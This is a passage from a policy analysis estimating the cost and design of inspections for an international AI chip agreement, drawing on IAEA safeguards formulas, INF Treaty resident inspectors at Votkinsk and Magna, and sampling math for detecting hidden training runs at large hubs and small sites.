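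Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, suggests that states planning their first reactors pay into a fund in advance for the safeguards they will need. A similar rule for AI could charge the owner or the government for each new supervised site. The budget would then grow with the number of sites, which the IAEA's budget does not do reliably, and owners would have a reason to consolidate their chips. The IAEA has had to absorb growth of only about 1 percent a year in the number of places it safeguards. The stock of AI chips is growing far faster, and even if the number of sites grows more slowly than the stock, a budget fixed two years in advance would soon be far too small.

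Hiring may limit growth as much as money does. In 2024 the IAEA held its introductory safeguards course for 11 new inspectors, about 4 percent of its core inspector group. An AI agreement that took effect within months would need hundreds of trained people almost at once, most of whom would have to come from the data center or chip industry.

The averages also depend on the budget ceiling, which reflects what governments were willing to pay. The agency planned its inspections to fit. If member states had doubled the budget, the cost per place would have roughly doubled too, presumably with a better chance of detecting a violation. The €139,000 figure is therefore evidence of what an inspectorate can do with that much money, but it doesn't show how much a particular detection probability costs.

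### Work that others pay for

The IAEA's budget covers only part of the work of nuclear verification. Safeguards agreements require states to maintain a national system that records nuclear material and reports on it to the agency. Operators supply the underlying records and give inspectors access. The IAEA's accounts do not include what governments and operators spend on this work. That spending could easily exceed the agency's own budget, because every facility needs people to keep records and accompany inspectors.

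Some regions also have their own inspectorates. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, visit nuclear sites in Europe to check that operators follow European rules, according to *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* by Foro Nuclear, the Spanish industry association. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency for accounting and control, which is a party to their safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Both organizations work on the same material as the IAEA with their own staff and budgets, which are not included in the €190.2 million.

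Member states provide equipment and expertise too. In 2024 the IAEA shared the use of 411 surveillance cameras that belonged to national or regional authorities. It could send samples to 26 laboratories in various countries besides its own. Twenty-four support programs supplied research, equipment, materials, and access to facilities for training inspectors. Findlay adds that governments can lend the agency experts free of charge. Austria lets the IAEA use its headquarters in Vienna, a contribution valued in the accounts at €7.5 million a year for the whole agency.

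Relying on national inspectors lowers the international agency's costs, but the work still has to be done and may even increase. Suppose checking a site takes ten inspector-days a year. If national inspectors do seven of them, the agency still has to do the other three and might spend one more day reviewing the national reports. Its own effort falls from ten days to four, while the total rises from ten to eleven. An AI inspectorate could report a similar saving by asking each government to check its own data centers first.

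How much an inspectorate can safely delegate depends on whom it suspects. National systems help the IAEA find errors and theft, but a government that wants to cheat can give its own inspectors false instructions. Similarly, even if American inspectors checked the serial numbers in an American AI hub competently, the Chinese government would still want to check them itself. A regional body is harder for any one government to control, particularly if its members distrust each other. In Argentina and Brazil, which were once nuclear rivals, inspectors from each country check facilities in the other. The United States and China might accept a bilateral arrangement like this more easily than a large new international agency, and each would then have an incentive to pay for good inspections of the other.

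Delegation also works badly where the national authority is weak. The IAEA reports that some states have never set up the required accounting system, and that some authorities lack the legal powers, money or technical skill they need, or enough independence from the operators they oversee. Dealing with these problems takes the agency extra time and money. In a two-year pilot program to strengthen the authorities of seven states, it carried out 96 activities, such as training events and technical visits. In 2024 it held 22 training events for more than 300 officials and other experts from 97 states.

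The same difficulty would appear among the owners of AI chips. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing already need accurate inventories for their own business and could give them to inspectors at little extra cost. A university or a small firm with three servers may have no one whose job is to keep such records up to date. If each of 10,000 small sites spent one working week a year on the register and on receiving visitors, the total would be more than 200 person-years, none of which would appear in the inspectorate's budget.

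## How inspection effort changes when the same stock is split

The IAEA's averages show the cost of inspecting a typical place, but not how that cost changes when an owner divides one large stock among several buildings. A directly relevant legal rule is paragraph 80 of *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1971 for agreements with states without nuclear weapons. It limits how many days inspectors may spend on routine inspections each year, and for some plants the limit depends on how much nuclear material they handle. States copied this formula into binding agreements, including East Germany's, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972).

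### The limits in paragraph 80

The limits are in inspector-days. The IAEA text counts one for each day on which a single inspector has access to a facility, for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make an inspector-year. Travel does not count. Each type of facility has its own yearly allowance:

- A reactor or a sealed store gets a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days, whatever its size.
- A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, gets 30 × √*E* days, with a floor of 1.5 inspector-years, or 450 days.
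- Any other facility, such as a factory for ordinary reactor fuel, gets a third of an inspector-year, or 100 days, plus 0.4 × *E* days.

*E* is the facility's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. This unit counts material more heavily the more useful it is for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 percent counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 5 percent as 0.0025. Ten tonnes of natural uranium equal one effective kilogram.

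These allowances apply only to facilities with more than five effective kilograms. At or below that amount, paragraph 79 permits at most one routine inspection a year. None of the limits cover visits to check a building's design or special inspections, which the agency can make when it finds a state's information inadequate. Splitting a stock therefore also creates work that the formula leaves out.

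### The same stock in more plants

Suppose a country processes 3,600 kilograms of plutonium a year, so that *E* is 3,600. A single plant would have an allowance of 30 × 60 = 1,800 days, enough for about five inspectors on every day of the year. If the country divides the work evenly among *S* plants, the total allowance is

*S* × 30 × √(*E*/*S*) = 30 × √(*E* × *S*)

The total therefore grows with the square root of the number of plants, so four times as many plants need twice the effort. This holds until each plant has only 225 effective kilograms, where the formula gives 450 days, the minimum per plant. With 3,600 effective kilograms, that happens at 16 plants. Beyond that, each additional plant adds 450 days. The table compares these totals with those for the other types of facility, using the same *E*.

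| Number of sites | *E* per site | Days per sensitive plant | Total, sensitive plants | Total, other facilities | Total, reactors or sealed stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,540 | 50 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 3,600 | 1,840 | 200 |
| 16 | 225 | 450 | 7,200 | 3,040 | 800 |
| 64 | 56.25 | 450 | 28,800 | 7,840 | 3,200 |

Going from one site to 64 multiplies the allowance by 16 for sensitive plants, by about 5 for other facilities and by 64 for reactors and sealed stores. The rule for other facilities has the same form as *fS* + *cN*, with a fixed 100 days per site plus 0.4 days per effective kilogram. Splitting increases their allowance relatively little because the material accounts for 1,440 of the 1,540 days at a single site. With a smaller stock, the fixed part would make up most of the total at a much smaller number of sites.

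How the operator uses the material can matter more than the number of sites. If the same 3,600 kilograms of plutonium were in one sealed store, the inspection allowance would be 50 days, a thirty-sixth of the processing plant's. This suggests that chips kept switched off under seal could need far less inspection than the same number of chips in use, even if the sealed chips were spread across more buildings.

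The inspection allowance drops abruptly when sites become very small. With 719 plants, each would hold slightly more than five effective kilograms, and the total allowance would be about 324,000 inspector-days. With 720 plants, each would hold exactly five and could have only one routine inspection a year. If each inspection took two inspectors two days, the total would fall to 2,880 inspector-days. The drafters could ignore this because no country was going to build 720 plutonium plants. An AI agreement could easily cover that many small sites, so its drafters would have to decide how to handle the threshold.

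### Where the square root came from

In 1971 the IAEA's magazine published essays by five of the negotiators, none of which explains the square root. *Safeguards*, the West German contribution (Ungerer, 1971), presents the limits as a guarantee against undue interference in countries that had accepted inspection. The American delegate Kratzer recalls a widespread desire to fix the pattern and duration of routine inspections more precisely than the agency's earlier rules did. Ryukichi Imai, from Japan's nuclear industry, wonders whether the paragraphs on inspection frequency would have been different if the committee had had more time.

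An American government review of the negotiations goes into more detail. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) reports that the review was completed in 1984 but stayed confidential until 1996. The delegates' own accounts suggest the formula was at least as much a political compromise as a technical result. It reflects how much inspection the industrial states would accept, which may differ from the amount needed to catch a violation.

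### How far actual effort falls below the limits

Inspectors usually spend much less time than the limits allow. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. A rough calculation with the 2023 figures shows the difference. Even if only half of the 724 facilities held more than five effective kilograms, and each of those had the smallest allowance of 50 days, their limits would add up to 18,100 inspector-days. Inspectors spent 14,302 calendar-days in the field at all facilities and other locations, including travel and rest.

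Paragraph 81 lists the considerations that determine the actual effort. They include the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, the state's nuclear ties with other countries, and technical progress such as better sampling. Soon after the negotiations, three researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center tried to turn the list into a number. Avenhaus, Gupta and Kraemer (1971), in *Application of Criteria in a Safeguards System*, proposed that the share of the limit actually used, *A*, should be

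*A* = 1 − 0.82*K* − 0.082*μ*

*K* measures how effective the state's accounting system is and *μ* measures how hard the material is to divert, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are at their maximum, the plant with a limit of 1,800 days gets about 180 days. If the national system is perfect but the material is easy to divert, it gets 324. If there is no effective national system, it gets about 1,650 even when the material is as hard to divert as possible. The researchers chose the weights themselves and tested them on hypothetical cases, so these figures do not measure what the IAEA did.

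Most of the saving in this proposal depends on trusting the national authorities. Rivals such as the United States and China would hardly trust each other's authorities at first, so inspections under an AI agreement between them would use most of whatever limit the agreement set, whereas IAEA inspections can stay well below the IAEA's own limit.

Avenhaus and colleagues also describe how having several facilities can help inspectors. When one plant extracts plutonium and another makes it into fuel, the same material appears in both plants' records, and the two operators would have to cover for each other to hide a diversion. For chips, inspectors could similarly compare the manufacturer's delivery records with the data center's. Splitting a stock could produce more records to compare if the sites had independent owners, but not if they were ten buildings of the same company.

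The IAEA still adjusts its effort to the country. According to Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, it has identified six factors for doing so, including the type of safeguards agreement in force. The differences between countries can be large. Findlay puts the cost of the additional verification in Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement at €17.1 million a year, equal to about 9 percent of the agency's worldwide spending on verification in 2023.

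The agency can also distribute its effort unevenly within a country because, as Kratzer notes, it may combine the allowances of all facilities of the same type. With 16 sensitive plants and a combined allowance of 7,200 days, it could spend 1,200 days at one suspicious plant and 400 at each of the other 15. The state may ask for consultations if it thinks the inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities. Pooling would be even more useful for AI chips, because the operator of a small site could not assume that inspectors would spend only that site's share of the time there.

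### Small modular reactors

The nuclear industry may soon provide a real example of splitting. Small modular reactors are built in factories and produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity each, while most new large reactors produce 1,000 megawatts or more. A country could replace one 1,200-megawatt reactor with four of 300 megawatts or sixteen of 75. Since paragraph 80 allows 50 days of inspection per reactor, whatever its size, the inspection limit would rise from 50 days to 200 or 800.

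The increase in actual work would depend on where the reactors are. A cancelled American project would have put six reactors with a combined 462 megawatts into one plant. The model text's definition of a facility includes "a reactor", so on a literal reading the plant would count as six facilities with a combined limit of 300 days. But inspectors could visit all six in one trip. If the same reactors were in six remote towns, the limit would be the same, but inspectors would have to travel much more.

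Findlay expects small reactors to contain less nuclear fuel and therefore to need fewer inspector hours each. Some would be sealed and run for up to 30 years without refueling, so there would be no regular fuel changes to check. But inspectors could not look directly at the fuel, and would have to rely more on seals and perhaps continuous remote monitoring. Remote locations would make unannounced inspections especially difficult. Some designs have no staff on site, and it is unclear who would receive the inspectors. Others would sit on barges or trucks, so inspectors would also have to track the reactors' locations.

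Some developers of small reactors plan to use uranium enriched to as much as 20 percent, while ordinary reactors use around 5 percent. A kilogram at 20 percent counts for 16 times as many effective kilograms as one at 5 percent. A small reactor with a tenth of the uranium could therefore have a higher *E* than the large one it replaces.

Much of the early work comes from the variety of reactor designs. The IAEA's survey lists more than 90, and the agency plans to develop model inspection approaches for at least nine small or advanced reactor types. The agency would have to do this work for each design, whether a company built two copies or two hundred. Findlay says the agency now benefits because a few companies build most large reactors to a few familiar designs. AI chip sites may be easier in this respect, since many small clusters consist of similar eight-chip servers. An inspectorate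 could write one procedure for a common server and use it at thousands of sites, although the buildings would still differ.

None of these expectations are based on experience. In June 2025 only Russia and China had small modular reactors connected to the grid. Each had one, and neither reactor was under safeguards. Findlay says it is unclear how the cost of many reactors in remote places would compare with the cost of several on one site, and notes that even the IAEA's secretariat cannot give cost estimates for the coming decades.

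Uncertainty about the number of reactors is enough to explain this. The IAEA projects that world nuclear capacity will grow by 142 to 578 gigawatts between 2023 and 2050, with small reactors providing 6 percent of the added capacity in the low case and 24 percent in the high case. Applying these shares to the net growth gives at least 28 small reactors in the low case and at least 460 in the high case. Many would be in nuclear-armed states, where the agency does few inspections. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because its budget would depend on how many small sites owners decide to build.

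### An equivalent of *E* for chips

The number of H100-equivalents at a site is the obvious candidate for *E*. Like effective kilograms, H100-equivalents weight each item by what it can do. The rule of using inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, would also be useful. Inventory would normally be the larger figure at a data center, where chips stay for years. But a distributor's warehouse might hold only 2,000 chips at a time while 100,000 pass through in a year, and inspectors would need to check that flow.

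H100-equivalents leave out how the chips are connected. A thousand chips are much better suited to training one large model when they share a fast network than when they sit in isolated servers. Negotiators could give connected chips more weight, much as the effective kilogram gives disproportionate weight to highly enriched uranium. But enriching uranium further requires an enrichment plant, whereas an operator might rewire a data center in days. Giving isolated chips a lower weight would therefore be safe only if inspectors also monitored the network.

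Whether a square root would suit chips depends on what inspectors have to detect. Suppose they check a random sample and want a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 50 chips are missing, they have to check about 4.5 percent of the stock, which is 450 chips out of 10,000 or 4,500 out of 100,000, so the effort is proportional to the size of the stock. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of about 230 is enough for either stock, and the effort hardly depends on size. Effort that grows with the square root of the stock lies between these results, so it is a plausible compromise if inspectors care about both the number and the share of missing chips.

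How splitting the stock affects the number of chips inspectors must check also depends on the goal. If the goal is to notice 50 missing chips anywhere in a stock of 100,000, inspectors can check 4.5 percent of the chips at every site, and the total remains 4,500 whether there is one site or ten. If they have to detect a loss of 1 percent at each site separately, the total rises from about 230 chips at one site to about 2,300 at ten, and to more than 20,000 at a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each. When the sites are small, a goal for the whole country therefore requires far fewer checks than a goal for each site, but it lets a larger share of the chips at any one site disappear unnoticed.

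Chip inspections would very likely need a minimum effort per site, because every site takes some fixed effort to inspect. All three types of facility in paragraph 80 have a minimum allowance. The minimum for chips would have to be much lower than the 450 inspector-days a year for plutonium. At 450 days each, 1,000 sites would need 450,000 inspector-days a year, more than 30 times the IAEA's field effort in 2023. Even at 50 days each, they would need 50,000. At ten days each, they would need 10,000, which is less than the IAEA's current effort.

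The height of the floor strongly affects how far a stock can be split before inspection effort rises steeply. Suppose a hub of 100,000 chips needs 500 inspector-days a year, and the effort per site is proportional to the square root of its number of chips. A floor of five days per site would apply only below ten chips, which is under the draft agreement's threshold of 16, while a floor of 50 days would apply below 1,000 chips. Splitting the same stock across ten times as many sites takes about 3.2 times the effort if the sites stay large enough to be above the floor, and ten times the effort once the floor applies.

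Avoiding this by copying paragraph 79, which allows only one routine inspection a year at the smallest sites, would be riskier for chips than for nuclear material. The rule is fairly safe for nuclear material because five kilograms of plutonium is less than the eight that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, so a government would have to combine material from several places. Chips at different sites can work together over a network without being moved. Even alone, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could reach the draft agreement's training limit three times between annual visits.

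## Stationing inspectors permanently at a few large hubs

A hub with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about three hours, so inspectors who work only during the day could miss an entire violation. Hubs therefore need inspectors at night, on weekends and on public holidays, and this coverage accounts for most of the cost of supervising them.

### What a post around the clock costs

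An employee with a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but six weeks of leave, two weeks of public holidays and almost three weeks of training and illness would leave about 1,650 for duty. Keeping one person at a desk for all 8,760 hours of the year therefore takes 8,760 / 1,650 = 5.3 employees. A gate needs at least two people, so that one can search a truck while the other watches the road. A two-person post takes eleven employees in practice.

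One class of new inspectors at the IAEA also has eleven people. Their introductory course takes six months, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At that pace, an inspectorate could train enough inspectors to staff one or two such posts a year.

In 2023, the IAEA spent about €224,000 on verification per safeguards employee. At that rate, the two-person post would cost €2.4 million a year, including about €1.7 million in salaries and benefits. The true cost could be higher, because the IAEA has about two other safeguards employees for every inspector. If each resident inspector needed as much support, the post would cost more than €7 million. That estimate is probably too high, since many of those other employees study satellite images or states' reports, and their work would not triple just because the post is also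 staffed at night.

A hub needs more than one post. The table gives a rough estimate for a campus with 100,000 H100s, one cargo gate and one staff entrance. It assumes that 5 percent of the chips need repair or replacement each year, and the owner installs 20,000 new ones in eight-chip servers. It also assumes that two inspectors spend half an hour on each repair and a quarter of an hour on each new server.

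| Task | Hours a year | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo gate, two people around the clock | 17,520 | 10.6 |
| Staff entrance, one person around the clock | 8,760 | 5.3 |
| Camera and alarm room, one person around the clock | 8,760 | 5.3 |
| Hall checks, two people for eight hours every day | 5,840 | 3.5 |
| Repairs and replacements | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| Deliveries | 1,250 | 0.8 |
| Site chief, deputy, records officer and technician | 6,600 | 4.0 |
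| Total | 53,730 | 32.6 |

The total comes to about €7.3 million a year, or 6,700 eight-hour days. That is almost half the number of calendar-days IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

About 25 of the 33 employees staff the gates and the camera room or run the site, so the campus would need them however many chips it held. In the earlier formula, this makes the fixed cost *f* about €5.7 million for a hub, about 40 times the IAEA's average cost per place, and the cost per chip *c* only about €16. Doubling the number of chips behind the same gates would add seven employees. Splitting the original 100,000 chips between two campuses would add 25, because the second campus would need its own gates, camera room and management.

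Adding a building inside the fence increases staffing less than adding a gate. An extra hall that takes a pair of inspectors one hour a day adds less than half an employee, while a second cargo gate adds almost eleven. An agreement could therefore save money by requiring operators to close all but one cargo gate, if fire regulations and the volume of traffic allow it.

These fixed costs also determine how large a site has to be before permanent inspectors make sense. The two-person gate post alone costs €24 per chip a year at a site with 100,000 chips, but €2,400 at a site with 1,000, or about 8 percent of the 2025 price of an H100.

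### Two missile plants

The closest precedent for stationing inspectors at a factory gate is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, just west of the Urals, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and the Soviets monitored one at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Monitoring began in July 1988 and ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, an American defense agency. The American mission at Votkinsk was later extended under START, the treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

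According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, the residents at Votkinsk included 23 employees of an American contractor, among them technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks, as well as a few military officers. A nurse who worked there recalled that everyone also took 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic leaving the plant. So it took about 30 people on site to watch one plant and look after themselves. The 33 employees in the estimate above would have more gates to cover but no kitchen or clinic to run, because they would live in a normal town. A hub in a remote or closed area would need more people.

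The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimates that the United States paid $45 million to $50 million to set up the post at Votkinsk and would pay $10 million to $20 million a year to run it. Hosting the Soviets at Magna would cost another $20 million to $30 million a year. These estimates of running costs were probably too high, since Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, cites a later estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, of $12.4 million a year for both sites together.

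The lower figure is a little over $30 million in today's prices. It covers inspecting one plant and hosting inspectors at another, so it is also a fair guess at what the two governments together spent on a single plant. The inspecting side's share was probably less than half, but that would still be more than the €7.3 million estimated for the hub. Krass also notes that the official figures leave out most of the inspection agency's personnel costs, because the government treated its military staff as free. The hub estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

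Adding sites brought hardly any savings per site. For START, the Congressional Budget Office expected each side to monitor four or five plants in the other country, with 60 to 80 staff changes a year in each country, or about 15 per plant, the same as at Votkinsk.

Permanent gate monitoring later fell out of favor. Krass calculates that it cost about ten times as much as all the ordinary INF inspections in a year and doubts that the extra benefit was worth it. $12.4 million would have paid for about 200 American inspections of Soviet bases, at an average of $60,000 each. Building enough missiles to change the military balance takes a long time, so it was tolerable to notice the first one some weeks late. At a large AI hub, however, the violation could be over before the next visit, which makes permanent presence much easier to justify.

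The INF experience is weaker evidence that such monitoring detects cheating. Krass points out that by the late 1980s neither government had a military reason to break the treaty, and both had strong political reasons to make it work.

### The daily routine

Gate control would be stricter at a hub than at the missile plants. Soviet inspectors at Magna observed or inspected every vehicle that left, but they only had to measure cargo that might be as large as a Pershing II stage, which was 3.68 meters long. A single AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a hub would have to open vans and toolboxes as well as trucks, and someone would have to search staff as they leave. The operator's own guards could do this while an inspector watches.

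Searching only a random sample of vehicles would save little and would greatly reduce the chance of catching a thief who needs only a few vehicles. If inspectors search a share *p* of vehicles and the stolen chips leave in *k* of them, the chance of finding some is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If they search one vehicle in ten, a thief who makes 22 trips has a 90 percent chance of being caught. But 1,000 chips fit in 125 servers, which a few trucks could carry, and with three trucks the chance is only 27 percent. A pair of inspectors on permanent duty could search every vehicle at most sites. At ten minutes per vehicle, they can handle about 1,000 a week, twice the traffic at Magna. A campus still under construction could easily exceed that and need a second pair.

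Inside the halls, inspectors walk with an escort and check randomly chosen chips. A pair checking one chip every five minutes needs almost seven weeks to get through the 4,500-chip sample calculated earlier, which would probably reveal a loss of 50 chips. Because this is slow, inspectors rely on the gate for a quick warning and use the hall checks to find out whether anything got past it.

Repairs create the best opportunities for deception because chips legitimately leave their racks. A technician could label a working chip as broken and replace it with a fake, so inspectors watch the exchange, record both serial numbers, test the replacement, and lock the broken chip in a sealed cage. With 5,000 repairs a year, this happens about 14 times a day. The inspectorate could reduce the work by having the operator repair failed servers in batches at fixed hours, but expensive machines would then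 sit idle for longer.

The inspector in the camera room watches the unstaffed halls and stretches of fence, and sends colleagues to check anything unusual. Reviewing recordings on site also avoids sending images of a sensitive building abroad, which may make the host more willing to accept cameras.

### Forbidden work on chips that never move

Resident inspectors would quickly notice if an operator barred them from a hall or drove servers out through a hole in the fence. They would also notice if someone switched on many chips that were supposed to stay off, because running chips need a lot of power and cooling. But a forbidden training run on chips already in use looks almost the same as permitted work to an inspector standing in the aisle.

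Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips do, and that inspectors check it until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 278,000 hours on one H100 at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. A hub with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use only 0.03 percent of its annual capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.97 percent of the hub's chip-hours.

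Random checks could achieve this with little computing. Suppose the operator has to enter false work in the register to hide the run, and that repeating any false entry on a trusted machine shows that it is false. If inspectors repeat 20 randomly chosen chip-hours a day, they have about a 90 percent chance of catching a run completed within one day, and about the same chance of catching the same run by the end of a year if the operator spreads it over that year. In practice, inspectors would need a much larger trusted machine, because a large training run links thousands of chips and no single chip's work can be repeated without data from the others. States may also find ways to make false entries pass the test, as Baker and colleagues expect for today's technical methods.

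Permanently stationed inspectors make such checks more reliable because they can copy the data from a running machine at a moment the operator cannot predict and guard the trusted machine afterwards. They also help with a simpler method that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. The operator divides the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups can still answer users' text requests, but they cannot easily train a large model together. One group alone would need about 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

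This method requires physical access but no access to the operator's code. A hub with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups, and a resident team could check the cables of 26 groups a day, covering them all within a month. Quarterly visits would give the operator enough time to connect the groups, complete a run and disconnect them. Better algorithms for training over slow connections would weaken the method, so the limit on the connections might have to be lowered over time.

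Even immediate detection is of limited use if nobody can act on it. On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant. American inspectors wanted to scan it with CargoScan, an X-ray machine for distinguishing banned SS-20s from the permitted SS-25s that the plant still made, but Soviet officials did not yet accept that the machine was ready for use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the railcar stood under American observation for more than a week before the Soviets took it out unscanned, and two more followed. The inspectors photographed the first missile and had its canister opened, but they could not stop the train. Scanning began by the end of March, after Secretary of State James Baker protested and a joint team of experts spent five days at the plant.

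A month was fast for diplomacy, but a hub could complete more than 200 forbidden runs in that time. An agreement that relies on resident inspectors at hubs of this size probably needs to give them the right and the means to cut the power when an operator blocks a check. Preparations can also take a long time. CargoScan came into use 20 months after the inspectors arrived, whereas the draft AI agreement gives governments 120 days to consolidate their chips.

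### Espionage and familiarity

Hosts have good reason to worry about what resident inspectors might learn. The Congressional Budget Office reports that the United States spent about $100 million to protect communications around Magna from Soviet eavesdropping, several times what it cost to host the inspectors for a year. The Americans needed 50 to 60 people for each three-week stay of the Soviet team, while the American team at Votkinsk had 30. If the host of an AI hub also employed nearly two people for every inspector, and each cost as much as an inspector, it would pay €12 million to €15 million a year, about twice as much as the inspectorate.

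An AI company might worry even more about its trained models than about its building. A model can fit on a few storage drives, and a hub that serves a whole company probably holds all its best models. Concentrating chips therefore also concentrates secrets, though it leaves fewer places to protect. Escorts and a ban on personal electronics would cost much less than the alternatives. Where inspectors need information from the machines, engineers would have to build devices that output only the answer to one agreed question.

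CargoScan, one such device, cost about $40 million, including development. It was meant to identify the missile without revealing the design of the SS-25's motors, but the Soviet government still worried that the X-rays would reveal too much. At Magna, the Soviets used no comparable machine and relied on looking and measuring, which was much cheaper. Inspectors need expensive equipment when permitted and forbidden items look alike, as they do in computing.

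Long stays also create the opposite problem, because inspectors may come to like or depend on the people they are supposed to check. In Utah, clubs and businesses invited the Soviet inspectors to give talks and attend sports events. American escorts went with them, and private home visits were not allowed. The Federation of American Scientists history records that residents at Votkinsk lived on about one hectare, had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave it, and always had an escort outside. The nurse nevertheless remembered dinners with Soviet officials at a country house in the forest.

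The usual remedy is to rotate staff. Teams changed every three weeks at Votkinsk and every month at Magna. However, newcomers don't know what is normal at the site and may overlook something odd. The Americans reduced this problem by sending the same people back. Between October 1989 and May 1991, seven officers served 14 terms as team leader at Votkinsk. In 1990 prices, transport for each change cost $45,000 to $80,000, or roughly $1 million a year for 15 changes. The Soviets saved money by sending many of their inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights.

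The inspectorate can also pair inspectors from rival countries, which costs nothing extra if the post already needs two people. Or it can send a separate team without warning to repeat some of the residents' checks. Four people making four three-day visits a year would spend 48 person-days in the field. At the IAEA's average cost per person-day, this would come to about €640,000 and add about 9 percent to the cost of the hub.

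### Other long stays

Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, shows how complex a single site can be. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) called the inspection system there the most challenging the IAEA had faced. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the agency and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the plant since 2005 to analyze the samples inspectors take there. Yet in 2024 the owner did not expect to complete the plant until the 2026 fiscal year. A hub can therefore require costly inspections long before it is fully in operation.

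The public figures do not show what Rokkasho alone costs, but they indicate the scale of the host's effort. *Human and Financial Resources*, from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, lists 160 staff, including 30 inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and a yearly budget of $30 million. The center has offices in Tokyo, Tokai and Rokkasho, so only part of the money goes to the plant.

At an AI hub, the trusted machine for repeating computations would serve the role of the laboratory. Both sides would have to inspect its hardware and guard it permanently, which is much easier to afford for ten hubs than for a thousand small sites. In other respects, a hub should be simpler than Rokkasho because its halls contain thousands of nearly identical racks.

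The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors daily access, on request, to the country's main enrichment plant at Natanz. Findlay puts the cost of the additional verification at €17.1 million a year. At the IAEA's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 76 people, or a little more than two of the hubs estimated above. The comparison is loose because the money covered work all over Iran, from enrichment plants to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Findlay says most of the funding for the remaining work now comes from the IAEA's regular budget instead of voluntary contributions.

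International inspectors have stayed at chemical weapons destruction plants for as long as the plants operated. The Congressional Budget Office expected inspection and compliance under an early agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cost the American side $15 million to $70 million a year, not counting the destruction itself. These posts are temporary because the inspectors can leave once the last weapon is gone. The same would be true of a site where operators destroy surplus AI chips.

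Inspectors may not need to watch the whole process. Krass describes how inspectors verified the destruction of tanks under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe by recording the serial numbers beforehand and returning afterwards to examine the pieces. With chips, this would be safe only if inspectors could identify them by something harder to fake than a label.

American nuclear power plants have a much cheaper form of permanent inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and moves them after at most seven years. They live nearby and may enter at any time, but they do not provide round-the-clock coverage. Even if their shifts never overlapped, two inspectors working 1,650 hours each would be on site for only 38 percent of the year. At the IAEA's average cost per inspector, they would cost about €450,000, one-sixteenth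 of the estimate for the hub.

Two resident inspectors could not reliably catch a violation that takes three hours. But if the chips are in groups of 128 and a forbidden run takes 90 days, the inspectors would have time to check every group's cables more than once before the run finished. Cameras and seals would then have to cover the gate at night. An operator that accepts slower connections between its chips could make inspection much cheaper, but it could no longer use the hub for large training runs, even those the agreement permits.

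## Visiting many small sites at intervals

Inspectors would visit most small sites for a day at a time, with weeks or months between visits. A university with three eight-chip servers, for example, does not need inspectors around the clock, and no inspectorate could afford to station them there. With periodic visits, the chance of catching a violation depends on how many sites the inspectors visit, how many sites are involved in the violation, and how likely the inspectors are to arrive in time and notice it.

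### The chance of reaching the right site

Suppose an agreement covers *S* sites, *v* of them break the rules, and inspectors visit *k* sites chosen at random. Each violating site escapes a visit with probability 1 − *k*/*S*. All of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *k*/*S*)^*v*, so the chance that inspectors reach at least one is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*S*)^*v*

With 1,000 sites and 100 visits a month, inspectors have a 10 percent chance of reaching a single violating site within a month. If they draw a new random sample each month, the chance rises to 47 percent after six months. If 20 sites break the rules, the chance of reaching at least one of them in the first month is 88 percent.

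Inspectors could also visit every site once in each ten-month round, which would give them a 60 percent chance of reaching the single site within six months. But after a visit, an operator would know that nobody will return until the next round. Choosing a new sample of sites each month avoids this problem, though some sites would then go much longer than ten months without a visit.

These figures assume that inspectors notice the violation whenever they visit a violating site. If they notice it only with probability *q*, the term *k*/*S* becomes *qk*/*S*. If *q* is 50 percent, the three chances fall from 10, 47 and 88 percent to 5, 26 and 64 percent.

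### When more sites require more visits

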